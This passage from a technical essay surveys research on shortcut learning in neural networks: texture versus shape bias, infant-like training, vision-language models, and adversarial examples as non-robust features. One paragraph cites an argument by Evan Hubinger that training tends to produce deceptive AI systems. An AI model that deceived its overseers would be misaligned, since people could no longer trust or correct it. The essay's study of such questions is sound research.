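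*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) also found more shortcut learning in networks trained from scratch than in fine-tuned ones. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), pretraining on 1.2 million labelled images improved a network that was learning to recognize blond hair, but the network still performed much worse than a generative classifier without pretraining. A generative classifier learns what the images in each class look like.

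Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analysed a simplified network mathematically and found that the sizes of the starting weights in its layers determine whether fine-tuning reuses the features learned in pretraining. In some settings, the pretraining task has no effect on the result of fine-tuning. Relatively small starting weights in the earlier layers let the network reuse those features and keep refining them.

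A model may also carry the wrong structure over from its training data to new tasks. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from a dataset. The measure correlates with performance outside the training distribution but, according to the paper, guarantees nothing about a specific task. A follow-up, *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), found that pretraining on data with more of this structure led to better results on later tasks. Yet *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that models pretrained on the paths of orbiting bodies did not apply Newton's mechanics when adapted to new physics tasks. The models had learned to predict orbits well, but this had not made Newton's mechanics the easy rule for them to learn next.

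Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, offer an explanation for some of the mixed results. They prove that, in a simple linear classifier, pretraining has a lasting effect only in directions in which the fine-tuning inputs don't vary. In the toy case, suppose colour is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and shape is +1 for a triangle and −1 for a square. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and answers "A" if the sum is positive. Colour and shape are equal in every fine-tuning image, so each step of fine-tuning changes both weights by the same amount and leaves the difference between them as it was after pretraining. For a blue triangle, the sum is the shape weight minus the colour weight, so pretraining decides the answer. Once the fine-tuning set includes blue triangles, the data determine that difference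 too.

On this account, pretraining can break an exact tie but can't correct a shortcut that works for most of the training images and fails for the rest. Experiments on larger networks partly support this. When a tint predicted the class in training but not in the test, pretrained networks did only slightly better than networks trained from scratch would have done at the same ordinary accuracy. Their advantage was substantial when the test images were upside down or had a tint absent from training.

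This seems to conflict with the compression account, in which shortening the description of the intended rule should let the model switch to it with less training data, even when the shortcut is imperfect. But the comparison holds ordinary accuracy fixed, so pretraining could still have improved accuracy on both kinds of image. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that pretraining did help against shortcuts, because the models generalized better from the few examples that contradicted them. The compression account would predict this if pretraining shortened the description of the intended rule.

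Cohen-Wang and colleagues also varied the fine-tuning data. In the CelebA collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so gender is a shortcut for hair colour. A pretrained network fine-tuned on the whole collection was hardly more robust than one trained from scratch. They then fine-tuned the same pretrained network on just 64 pictures of women, made up of 32 photographs and a copy of each with the hair colour edited. This made it accurate and much more robust, including on men. Networks trained from scratch on such pictures needed many more of them to reach a similar accuracy. Pretraining had apparently made hair colour easy to learn, but the network relied on it only when the fine-tuning data ruled out the alternatives. Donoway and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which pretraining leaves so few possible rules that a single example can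 identify the right one. For instance, one labelled blue triangle would be enough if the only possible rules were to classify by colour or by shape.

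## Texture and shape in image recognition

In most of the experiments so far, researchers built images so that two cues would agree, but cues also agree in ordinary photographs. A photograph of a cat shows both its outline and its fur, and either may be enough to identify the animal. Many researchers used to think that convolutional networks recognized objects by their outlines, with early layers finding edges and later layers combining them into parts and then whole objects. Other results suggested that the networks relied on texture. They could still classify images after researchers had destroyed the overall layout, but they did badly on sketches, which keep the outline and lose the texture.

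### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested the two views with images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with elephant skin. (CNN stands for convolutional neural network.) They made the images with style transfer, which keeps the layout of one picture and replaces its surface patterns with those of another. The shapes came from 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds. The textures came from 48 pictures, which showed skin or fur for animals and, for man-made objects, often many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles.

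The test had 1,280 mixed images in 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues used only source pictures that all four networks in the test classified correctly. People saw each mixed image for 0.3 seconds and then clicked one of 16 icons. In their instructions, the researchers didn't mention shape or texture and told people there was no right or wrong answer.

The *shape bias* is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

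shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, gave "Indian elephant" as its top answer for the cat with elephant skin. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* that either label, cat or elephant, is correct given only the information in the image, as with the blue triangle.

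A network can do well on ImageNet without using whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, which share ResNet-50's design except that they can only use small patches of the image and can't relate distant parts to each other. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, a BagNet ranked the correct class in its top five, out of 1,000 classes, for 70.0% of the test photographs, compared with 92.9% for the full ResNet-50.

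To prevent networks from relying on texture, researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This mostly preserved the objects' outlines, but the texture no longer indicated the class. When trained and tested on these images, a BagNet limited to 9-by-9-pixel patches scored 10.0%, while ResNet-50 scored 79.0%. Training on the repainted images also raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%.

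The network trained on the repainted images scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs without further training, while a network trained on ordinary photographs scored only 16.4% on the repainted ones. Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs slightly raised the share of correct first guesses, from 76.1% with ordinary training to 76.7%. Like the blue triangles in the toy case, the repainted images are examples on which relying on texture fails, labeled the way people want.

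### Network or data

ResNet-50 can learn to go by shape, so inability doesn't explain why it usually doesn't. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger describes a case almost identical to the red triangles and blue squares. Hubinger says the network always goes by colour because that rule is simpler and easier for gradient descent to implement. He uses the example in a wider argument that training tends to produce deceptive AI systems.

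In the discussion under the post, one reader objected that the data matter more than ease of implementation, and cited the research on texture. Developers usually train image networks on random crops of photographs. The reader argued that most crops are too small to show a consistent shape but still show the texture, and that networks trained on larger crops rely on shape, as people do. Someone replied to reject this ranking of causes, arguing that data and inductive bias together determine what a network learns, so fixing only one still lets you get almost any rule by varying the other.

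*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) measured how cropping training images affects a network's preference for shape or texture. The standard method cuts out a random piece covering 8% to 100% of the photograph and enlarges it to full size. Switching to crops from the centre raised the shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4% for ResNet-50 and from 28.2% to 37.5% for AlexNet. It also rose for the other two networks tested. Random crops therefore push networks towards texture, but even with centre crops, all four networks still chose texture most of the time.

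Bigger gains came from combining several changes to the training images. Each row of this table adds one change to those above it. The last two columns show how often ResNet-50's top-ranked class was correct on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on hand-drawn sketches of the same classes.

| Change to training | Shape bias | Photographs | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
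| Distort the colours | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Add noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Use crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Apply the distortions more often | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Train three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Changing the architecture or the training objective had much smaller effects. Even networks designed to resemble the human visual system were about as biased towards texture as the rest. Hermann and colleagues conclude that people and networks may differ in this way mainly because they learn from different data. For example, most photographs in large collections show well-lit scenes, whereas people see objects in all kinds of light.

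The training objective can still make a difference. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) kept the architecture and data fixed and varied only how much a network learned to label images and how much it learned what they look like. Mixing the two objectives brought the network's shape bias closest to that of people. The paper also cites evidence that blurring an ordinary classifier's inputs can partly reproduce the strong shape bias of image-generating models, so some of the differences that researchers had credited to the objective may come from the data.

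The reply in the forum exchange is logically right, because random crops could not produce a texture bias in a network that was unable to use texture. But the question of which matters more has an answer once someone specifies a range of realistic changes. Changes to the training images mattered most among those that Hermann and colleagues tried.

A network may favour texture because it predicts the training labels better than shape does, even if texture is no simpler to learn. If training crops often cut off an object's outline, shape becomes the less reliable cue. The labels may add to this, because ImageNet includes many breeds of dog with similar outlines, and a network has to use finer detail to tell them apart. A learner with no preference between the cues would then lean towards texture.

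### Whether texture is the simpler cue

Networks may rely on texture because it is simpler for them. They can detect texture within a small patch, but have to combine distant parts of the image to detect an outline. However, a rule that uses only local information can still be long. A BagNet, which is a modified ResNet-50, needs many layers of learned weights to recognize 1,000 classes from tiny patches. Scimeca and colleagues estimated the weights needed for other cues, but not for texture.

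Hermann and colleagues came closer to measuring simplicity, in the sense of ease of learning. They trained networks on images in which shape and texture conflicted, once with the shape as the label and once with the texture. They varied the amount of training data from 5% to 100% of each set and recorded how accurate the networks became and how quickly. This method resembles the prequential coding described earlier, although they didn't convert the results into bits.

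The fairest comparison used Navon figures, which are large letters made up of small copies of another letter, such as a big H built from little S's. The large letter counts as the shape and the small ones as the texture. Both cues draw on the same 26 letters, so a perfect learner could do equally well on either. AlexNet and ResNet-50 both learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and time to learn the large letter than the small ones. Shape also did not appear harder to learn overall in the style-transfer images or in photographs with different kinds of added noise, but nobody knows how much of each cue can be recovered from those images.

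Small letters are not much like fur or other natural textures, so networks may still find natural textures simpler than natural shapes despite the Navon result. But the result counts against a general rule that networks find small repeated patterns easier than large outlines. The best direct evidence therefore gives little support to the usual explanation of texture bias.

People's preference for shape is also weak evidence of what they find simple. They may rely on shape because it helps them recognize things in many conditions. A cat, for example, keeps its shape in the dark, in the rain and in a cartoon. These experiments did not measure whether shape takes people less effort to learn.

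The texture results show that networks trained in the standard way generalize differently from people when they learn from labeled ordinary photographs, even though the labels fit what people see. This counts against the hopeful argument, but it doesn't establish, as people often suggest, that the simpler cue for networks differs from the simpler cue for people. Part of the reason for the different generalization is that training makes texture more useful to the network than it is to people. Even networks with exactly the same inductive bias as people could learn unintended rules from photographs that leave out much of what people learn from.

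### Preferring a cue and relying on it

A conflict test measures a network's preference, meaning which cue determines its answer when two cues point to different answers. Preference can differ from reliance, which is how much worse the network does when a cue is missing. For example, a network that can identify 90% of animals by texture alone and 85% by shape alone might follow texture in nearly every conflict, yet lose little accuracy if the texture were removed.

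In the shape game, a blue triangle tests preference and a green one tests reliance. Predicting how a network will behave after a distribution shift may require both measurements.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured reliance on visual cues by removing one cue at a time. They took 50 photographs from each of 16 categories and made four altered versions of every photograph. One was greyscale, and another had its fine detail smoothed away to suppress texture. For the other two, they cut the photograph into either 9 or 36 squares and shuffled them. The 9 large squares still contain recognizable parts, so shuffling them mainly disrupts the overall outline, while cutting the photograph into 36 breaks up the parts as well. Twenty people saw the images for 0.2 seconds each and chose from a list of category names.

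Burgert and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away the texture in images, and 83% when they cut each image into nine squares and shuffled them. With 36 squares, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The researchers conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. The same architecture kept 62% after training with a modern recipe, which again suggests that training is a large part of the cause.

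These numbers fit poorly with the idea that ResNet-50 uses only texture. Shuffling leaves the texture inside each square intact, so a network that used only texture should have lost little accuracy, unless the new edges between squares caused errors. The 80% figure is weaker evidence, because the network might have lost much more accuracy if Burgert and colleagues had removed texture as thoroughly as shape. In a check on 800 photographs, they estimated that this kind of smoothing left about 52% of the texture, whereas shuffling 36 squares left about 18% of the shape.

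Burgert and colleagues also find three flaws in the 2018 test:

- Style transfer copies more than texture. A "chair texture" can include colours and recognizable bits of chair.
- The texture covers the whole image, including the background, so there is much more of it than of the shape.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

The first flaw suggests that the two teams partly disagree about definitions, since some of what the 2018 study counted as texture is local shape by the later definition. Both sets of results fit a network that recognizes small and medium-sized details and needs the overall outline less than one might expect. The icons probably don't fully explain people's preference. In the 1970s, the psychologist David Navon found that people process the large letter in a Navon figure faster than the small ones, and Malhotra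 and colleagues found that people often relied on overall arrangement when learning new objects.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked people to identify the shape or the texture in images from the 2018 set. Agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In an image of a keyboard covered in elephant skin, the keyboard can be hardly visible, and in other images people can't tell what the texture is meant to be. People's strong shape bias may therefore come partly from textures they could not name. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves noted that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognize.

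A ratio also doesn't measure how well a network recognizes either cue. In an example from Kim and colleagues, one model identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%, while another identifies them in 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, but the first identifies neither cue in 90% of images. A training method can raise the ratio just by making a network worse at recognizing texture.

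The size of the measured shape bias also depends heavily on which answers the networks are allowed to give. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose among all the ImageNet classes, the networks identified the shape in 4% of the conflict images on average and the texture in 21%. Restricting the answers to a small set of classes raised these figures to 20% and 30%. The shape bias calculated from these averages is 16% in the first case and 40% in the second, for the same networks and images. Both figures are below 50%, so the networks favor texture in both cases.

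Kim and colleagues built a new set of images that show either a clear shape or a clear texture, and scored the two separately. On these, convolutional networks identified 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. The shapes and textures belong to different classes, such as hourglasses and strawberries, so the two percentages don't measure which cue a network would use for the same object.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) uses a different test, which measures whether a network can use overall shape at all. Both images in each generated pair consist of the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other, so only the arrangement can distinguish them. A network scores a point for a pair only if it classifies both images correctly. With nine categories,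 this would happen by chance about once in 81 pairs.

The best of 86 models came close to people's scores. Two transformers with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy scored 23.6% and 77.8%. The first had learned from labelled photographs and the second from images paired with text. Training on images with altered textures, as in the 2018 study, greatly raised the shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. Such training evidently teaches a network to ignore texture without teaching it much more about how the parts of an object fit together.

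### Learning to see like an infant

Research finds that children favour shape by around the age of two. On the 2018 images, children aged four to six chose shape about 88% of the time. Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective* reports that young children identified familiar objects from silhouettes about as well as from realistic pictures, but did worse with blurred pictures and small patches of detail. In the 2018 study, by contrast, networks were much worse than people at recognizing silhouettes.

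Newborns see blurry, faint and nearly colourless images, and their vision takes years to mature. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested whether this early vision could explain the preference for shape. They collected measurements of human eyesight from birth to the age of 25 and altered a network's training images to match, making them sharper, more colourful and richer in faint detail as training progressed. The objects and labels stayed the same, and they tested every network on normal images.

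They trained ResNet-50 on 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. Normal training gave a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The strongest version of the infant-like training raised the shape bias to 0.90, within the human range. An intermediate version reached 0.83 but lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy. A milder version, in which the network aged four times as fast as in the strongest one, reached 0.70 and slightly improved accuracy, to 65.0%. A much stronger preference for shape therefore did not have to reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs, unlike in the experiments by Hermann and colleagues.

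Contrast affected shape bias more than blur did. To imitate an infant's weak sensitivity to contrast, Lu and colleagues broke each image down into waves and deleted the ones with small amplitudes. The strong waves mostly carry the layout of the object, while the weak ones carry much of its texture. In a separate comparison, the contrast change alone gave a shape bias of 0.73 and blur alone gave 0.41, against 0.34 for normal training and 0.85 for all three changes together. Most of these figures come from one trained network each.

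The order of the images also mattered. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the "ages", showing the network the same mixture of clear and degraded images in random order, its shape bias was lower. This suggests that early learning influences which cue a network uses later, even after texture becomes easier to extract. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning*, the study of texture shortcuts mentioned earlier, found that later training could quickly undo this kind of early advantage. The advantage lasted in Lu and colleagues' network, perhaps because contrast improved so slowly.

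Unlike repainting photographs or retraining the last layer, this training needs no images in which shape and texture conflict. It makes texture less available, in the sense used earlier, for part of the training, and the network learns the rest on its own. But people still had to know which cue they wanted. Lu and colleagues tried many settings on a smaller set of photographs and chose three partly for their shape bias. They then used those settings without further tuning on larger datasets and on eight other architectures, and the shape bias rose every time.

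Cai and Lin (2026) obtained related results in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*. They trained models without labels, first on infant-like images and then on normal ones. These models recognized objects better than models trained in the standard way, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data.

If early eyesight is part of why people rely on shape, then the difference between people and networks comes partly from experience. This slightly helps the hopeful argument, because developers can change what a network experiences more easily than what is simple for it. But they can do this only where they know which human experiences matter. For vision, Lu and colleagues could copy a schedule from decades of eye research, but comparable measurements may not exist for other things people want networks to learn.

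### Shapes that large models miss

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, have learned from far more images than the networks in the 2018 study. In 2024, Gavrikov and colleagues showed various vision-language models the original conflict images and asked which option best described each one. The models' shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, so they chose shape more often than texture but were well below people's 96%.

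Such a model usually consists of an image encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, and a language model that processes them. Gavrikov and colleagues suggest that combining the two makes a model favour shape more, but their direct comparisons are mixed. Five of eleven models had a higher shape bias than their own image encoder and six had a lower one. Only four of these differences were statistically significant, two in each direction. Much of the shape bias probably comes from the encoders, which had learned from images paired with text. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) supports this, reporting that adding language guidance while training an image network shifts its choices markedly from texture towards shape.

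A model that prefers shape in conflict images may still miss shapes that people see. Lu and colleagues tested models on 6,874 pictures in which the elements of a scene together form a larger object, which people usually spot without effort. The table shows how often each model named the hidden shape.

| Model | Hidden shapes named |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normal training | 8.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.5% |
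| ResNet-50, trained on repainted photographs | 14.3% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 15.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.2% |
| ResNet-50, strongest infant-like training | 36.2% |

The large models did badly even though they were instructed to look for a shape. They are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about the best current systems. The comparison between the three versions of ResNet-50 is less likely to become outdated. The version trained on repainted photographs had one of the highest shape biases on the 2018 test, yet it named less than half as many hidden shapes as the version with infant-like training.

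Other tests from the same period found similar weaknesses. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could match identical shapes that differed in orientation, colour, texture or surroundings. Leading models did far worse than people, especially with abstract shapes that belong to no familiar class. They also did much worse than people at matching abstract flat textures, so their trouble with shape did not come from being unusually good at texture. In *Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, February 2026), people scored 93.3% on a broad set of visual illusions and anomalies, while the best of more than 20 models scored 69.2%.

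In November 2026, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues tested newer open-weight models, which anyone can download, on seven kinds of conflict in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*. None set shape against texture. The closest was a related conflict that combined the coarse patterns of one photograph with the fine detail of another, but coarse patterns aren't the same as shape, and fine detail includes sharp outlines as well as texture.

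| | Chose the coarse image, neutral question | Chose the coarse image when told to |
|---|---|---|
| People | 79.5% | |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 44.1% | 56.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 42.1% | 57.1% |

None of the four models in the table favored the coarse image as strongly as people did, and the two Gemma models favored fine detail. Explicit instructions helped only a little, although the same models followed instructions almost perfectly when asked for the picture on the left or the right. In the 2024 study, too, prompts could move one model's shape bias only between 49% and 72%.

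Gavrikov and colleagues looked inside the models for the obstacle and found that several of the cues the models did not reliably use when instructed were hard to recover from the numbers that the image encoder passes to the language model. They then trained a few extra inputs to the encoder for each cue, leaving all the weights unchanged. With these inputs, the models chose the requested cue 87% to 99% of the time when the choice was between coarse and fine patterns or between foreground and background. Instructions had achieved at most 68%. The encoders could evidently extract the requested cue, but instructions in words came too late in the process to make them do so.

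## Predictive features that people do not perceive

People can see the cues discussed so far, such as colours, backgrounds and fur, but networks also use patterns that people don't notice. The main evidence comes from *adversarial examples*, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network misclassify them. To make one from an image, an attacker calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's output, changes all the pixels in the direction that most increases its error, and repeats this within a fixed limit. A common limit is 8 steps for each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. A photo of a dog changed this way still looks like a dog to a person, but the network classifies it as a frog with high confidence. The same image often fools other networks, including ones with a different architecture.

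Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise largely from real patterns in the data. On their view, the altered dog photograph contains a pattern that indicates frogs in ordinary photographs but that people don't perceive. Many researchers had previously treated adversarial examples as flaws in the networks, to be fixed by better training.

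### Useful and robust features

In this framework, a *feature* is any function *f* that turns an input *x* into a number, such as a score for how furry an image looks. The numbers are scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is *ρ-useful* if

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ *ρ*, with *ρ* > 0

where E is the average over the data. In other words, the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is *γ-robustly useful* if it stays useful after the worst change *δ* that an attacker is allowed to make:

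E[min over *δ* of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] ≥ *γ*, with *γ* > 0

A useful *non-robust feature* meets the first condition but fails the second even when *γ* = 0, so an attacker can reverse its relation to the label.

For example, suppose each image has 40,000 pixels. Every pixel is 0.01 brighter than average in one class and 0.01 darker in the other, and each pixel also varies randomly by about 1. A single pixel is almost useless for telling the classes apart. But the random variation in the average of all the pixels is only about 0.005, so the sign of that average gives the right class about 98% of the time. In the notation above, *ρ* is about 0.89. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.02 in the wrong direction, a fiftieth of the random variation, changes *ρ* to about −0.89, and the feature is then wrong about 98% of the time. The same attack would hardly affect an outline whose pixels differ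 from the background by 5.

Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the labels, whether or not people perceive it. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature".

### Training on labels that look wrong

Their main experiment used the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and a restricted version of ImageNet. It had five steps:

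1. Train a network in the normal way.
2. Pick a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as always taking the next class in the list.
3. Change the image slightly so that the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Label the changed image with the target class. To a person, the picture looks the same as before and the label looks wrong.
5. Train a new network on these images and labels only, then test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

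| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new network was never trained on a set in which the labels matched the visible content, and the test photographs were unaltered. It could only have scored this well if the alterations in its training images contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the target class. Quirks specific to the first network would not have helped the second classify unaltered photographs.

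In the version with random targets, the alterations might include faint traces of features that people do see. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. The result with fixed targets is harder to explain this way, because if every dog in the training data is labeled "frog", a network that learns from the visible content will call real dogs frogs when tested and be marked wrong.

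That version also closely resembles the toy case with triangles and squares. Two rules fit the altered training set, "name the class that comes after the one you see" and "go by the faint pattern", and they disagree on every ordinary photograph. A person could learn only the rule about visible content, but networks learn a mixture of the two. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, repeated the experiment with two ways of limiting the alterations. With one, the new network followed the faint pattern on 23.7% of test photographs and the rule about visible content on 40.4%. With the other, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%.

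Nakkiran also points out that the labels needn't look wrong. Renaming the classes gives every image its correct label, but each image still contains a faint pattern from the next class. A person who checked every image and label in this training set would find nothing to correct. A network trained on it would learn to associate the pattern for deer with the label "cat", and the pattern for cats with the label "bird". Going by the original result, it would assign 43.7% of ordinary photographs to the preceding class.

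### How they differ from shortcuts

A shortcut fails when a correlation breaks, as when a cow stands on a beach, but a non-robust feature may never fail this way. In the example with 40,000 pixels, the average brightness could predict the class in every natural image, and only a deliberate attack would reveal that the network relies on it. People might still not want the network to use it. So collecting more varied photographs, the usual remedy for shortcuts, may not make a network stop using such a feature.

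In practice the two problems overlap. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with random targets on five sets of medical images. On tissue slides, the new network scored 59%, while guessing would give 11%. They also compared standard training with *adversarial training*, in which developers attack the images during training to discourage the network from using fragile patterns. They tested both kinds of network on clean images and on images damaged by noise, blur, compression and the like.

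| | Tissue slides, clean | Tissue slides, damaged | Eye scans, clean | Eye scans, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 88.6% | 24.9% | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Adversarial training | 76.1% | 45.8% | 72.6% | 60.9% |

The fragile patterns raised scores by about 10 to 12 points on clean images from these two sources but seem to have lowered them by far more on damaged ones. Chest X-rays for pneumonia were an exception, as adversarial training didn't help there. The damage was artificial and the images were only 32 pixels wide, so it isn't clear how much a change of hospital or scanner would matter.

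*Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these patterns can also mislead a network on unaltered photographs. The study compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Only the standard network classified 5,002 of them correctly, and only the adversarially trained network classified another 2,140 correctly. Removing fine detail from those 2,140 photographs corrected the standard network on up to 31.8% of them. Fine patterns may have misled it on some of these, but any two networks disagree on borderline images, and almost any small change to the images will correct some of the errors. Another result fits this explanation quite well. When 2% was trimmed from the edges of all the photographs, about a third of the 2,140 dropped out of the group and roughly as many new ones replaced them.

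### Whether the hidden patterns are simpler

The relabelling experiment is evidence that networks generalize from their training in ways nobody intended. By itself, it isn't evidence about whether they prefer simple rules, because a learner without that preference would also use faint patterns if they improved its predictions. People often attribute the use of such features to a preference for simplicity anyway. For instance, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to a predisposition for "the most simplistic input features", but doesn't measure how simple the features are.

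The closest thing to a measurement suggests instead that networks generally learn useful robust features before useful non-robust ones, although they learn some non-robust ones early. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, used the kernel theory described earlier, in which a very wide network learns components with large eigenvalues first. They split the kernels of several networks into these components and checked how useful and how robust each one was. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) reports a proof that the components with the largest eigenvalues are the more robust ones.

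If "simple" means "learned early", many of the patterns people can't see are less simple for a network than the ones they can. This mildly supports the hopeful argument. A network would learn the faint patterns, like the watermarks in the earlier experiment, only once it had enough data to make them worthwhile. But the kernel theory describes idealized networks, and a feature can be robust without being what people intended the network to learn, as with a grassy background, which is quite robust in this sense.

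Simplicity bias can still make a network easier to attack. Shah and colleagues gave networks one simple cue and many complex ones, and found that a small change to the simple cue alone ruined a network's performance. The same change worked on every input. A classifier that used all the cues would have been much harder to fool, because an attacker would have had to alter a large share of them. These networks were fragile because they relied on the simplest rule, whereas with the photographs, networks seem to be fragile partly because they went beyond the simplest rules. I know of no reason to expect the same explanation to cover both cases, so I would not use the word "simplicity" to link them.

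### Bugs as well as features

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples contain no such features and instead exploit flaws particular to one network. The standard attack moves an image towards whatever the network associates with the target class, so it picks up real patterns of that class. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks on the same task and looked for changes that would fool the original network while those ten still gave the right answer. The resulting images fooled the original network 98.6% of the time. They fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for images from the standard attack. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with the new images, the network trained on them gave 75.9% of test photographs the label that training had attached to their visible content, and only 2.5% their correct class.

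Small changes to an image can fool a network even when the training data contain no fragile pattern. Nakkiran made images that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple rule separates the two classes and withstands very large changes to the images. After one pass through the data, a network had learned something close to this rule. By the time it had also fitted the wrong labels, changes about 90 times smaller than the simple rule could withstand fooled it on almost every image.

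Nakkiran also objects that the formal definition gives every dataset non-robust features, because for any robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the natural data. This seems right, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't fully capture the intuitive idea. The objection doesn't undermine the relabelling experiment, because a feature constructed arbitrarily in this way would not help a second network classify real photographs. In their reply to Nakkiran, Ilyas and colleagues say they never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that some do and would remain after the bugs were fixed.

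Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each kind is. They trained four extra copies of a network and measured how much an attack on the original changed the copies' answers. If the answers barely changed, they counted the attack as a bug. On CIFAR-10, about 64% of the successful attacks were bugs when the permitted change was smallest, but only 0.2% were when it was 8 steps out of 255. Small random crops, rotations and colour changes also affected the two kinds differently. Ordinary adversarial images kept their false class 95% of the time, whereas about 86% of the images built to fool only one network went back to the correct class.

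The same study bears on whether people can remove unwanted patterns by cleaning the data. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) used an adversarially trained network to build a training set that kept only the features this network used. Standard training on that set gave a network some resistance to attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that this resistance was weak under stronger attacks and suggested that the data were not the only source of the problem. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, the network trained on the cleaned set classified 2.0% of images correctly under an 8-step attack, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Most of the successful attacks were not bugs. The network had gone back to using fragile patterns, apparently because the robust features in the cleaned images were themselves built from fragile ones.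 Filtering the training set did not determine which features the network would use.

### Interference inside the network

A newer explanation starts from how networks store features. A layer with 20 units can represent 20 features as directions at right angles to each other, so none affects the others. If it has to represent 100 features, some directions must overlap, which is called *superposition*. This works well on natural inputs because only a few features are present at a time, and the network can learn to ignore the slight interference between them.

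*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that attackers exploit this interference. Suppose 100 features each overlap with the "frog" feature by 0.1. An attacker who activates each by 0.1 raises the reading for "frog" by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as if a frog were there. The image would contain faint traces of many unrelated things but no frog pattern, which would explain why the alterations look like noise.

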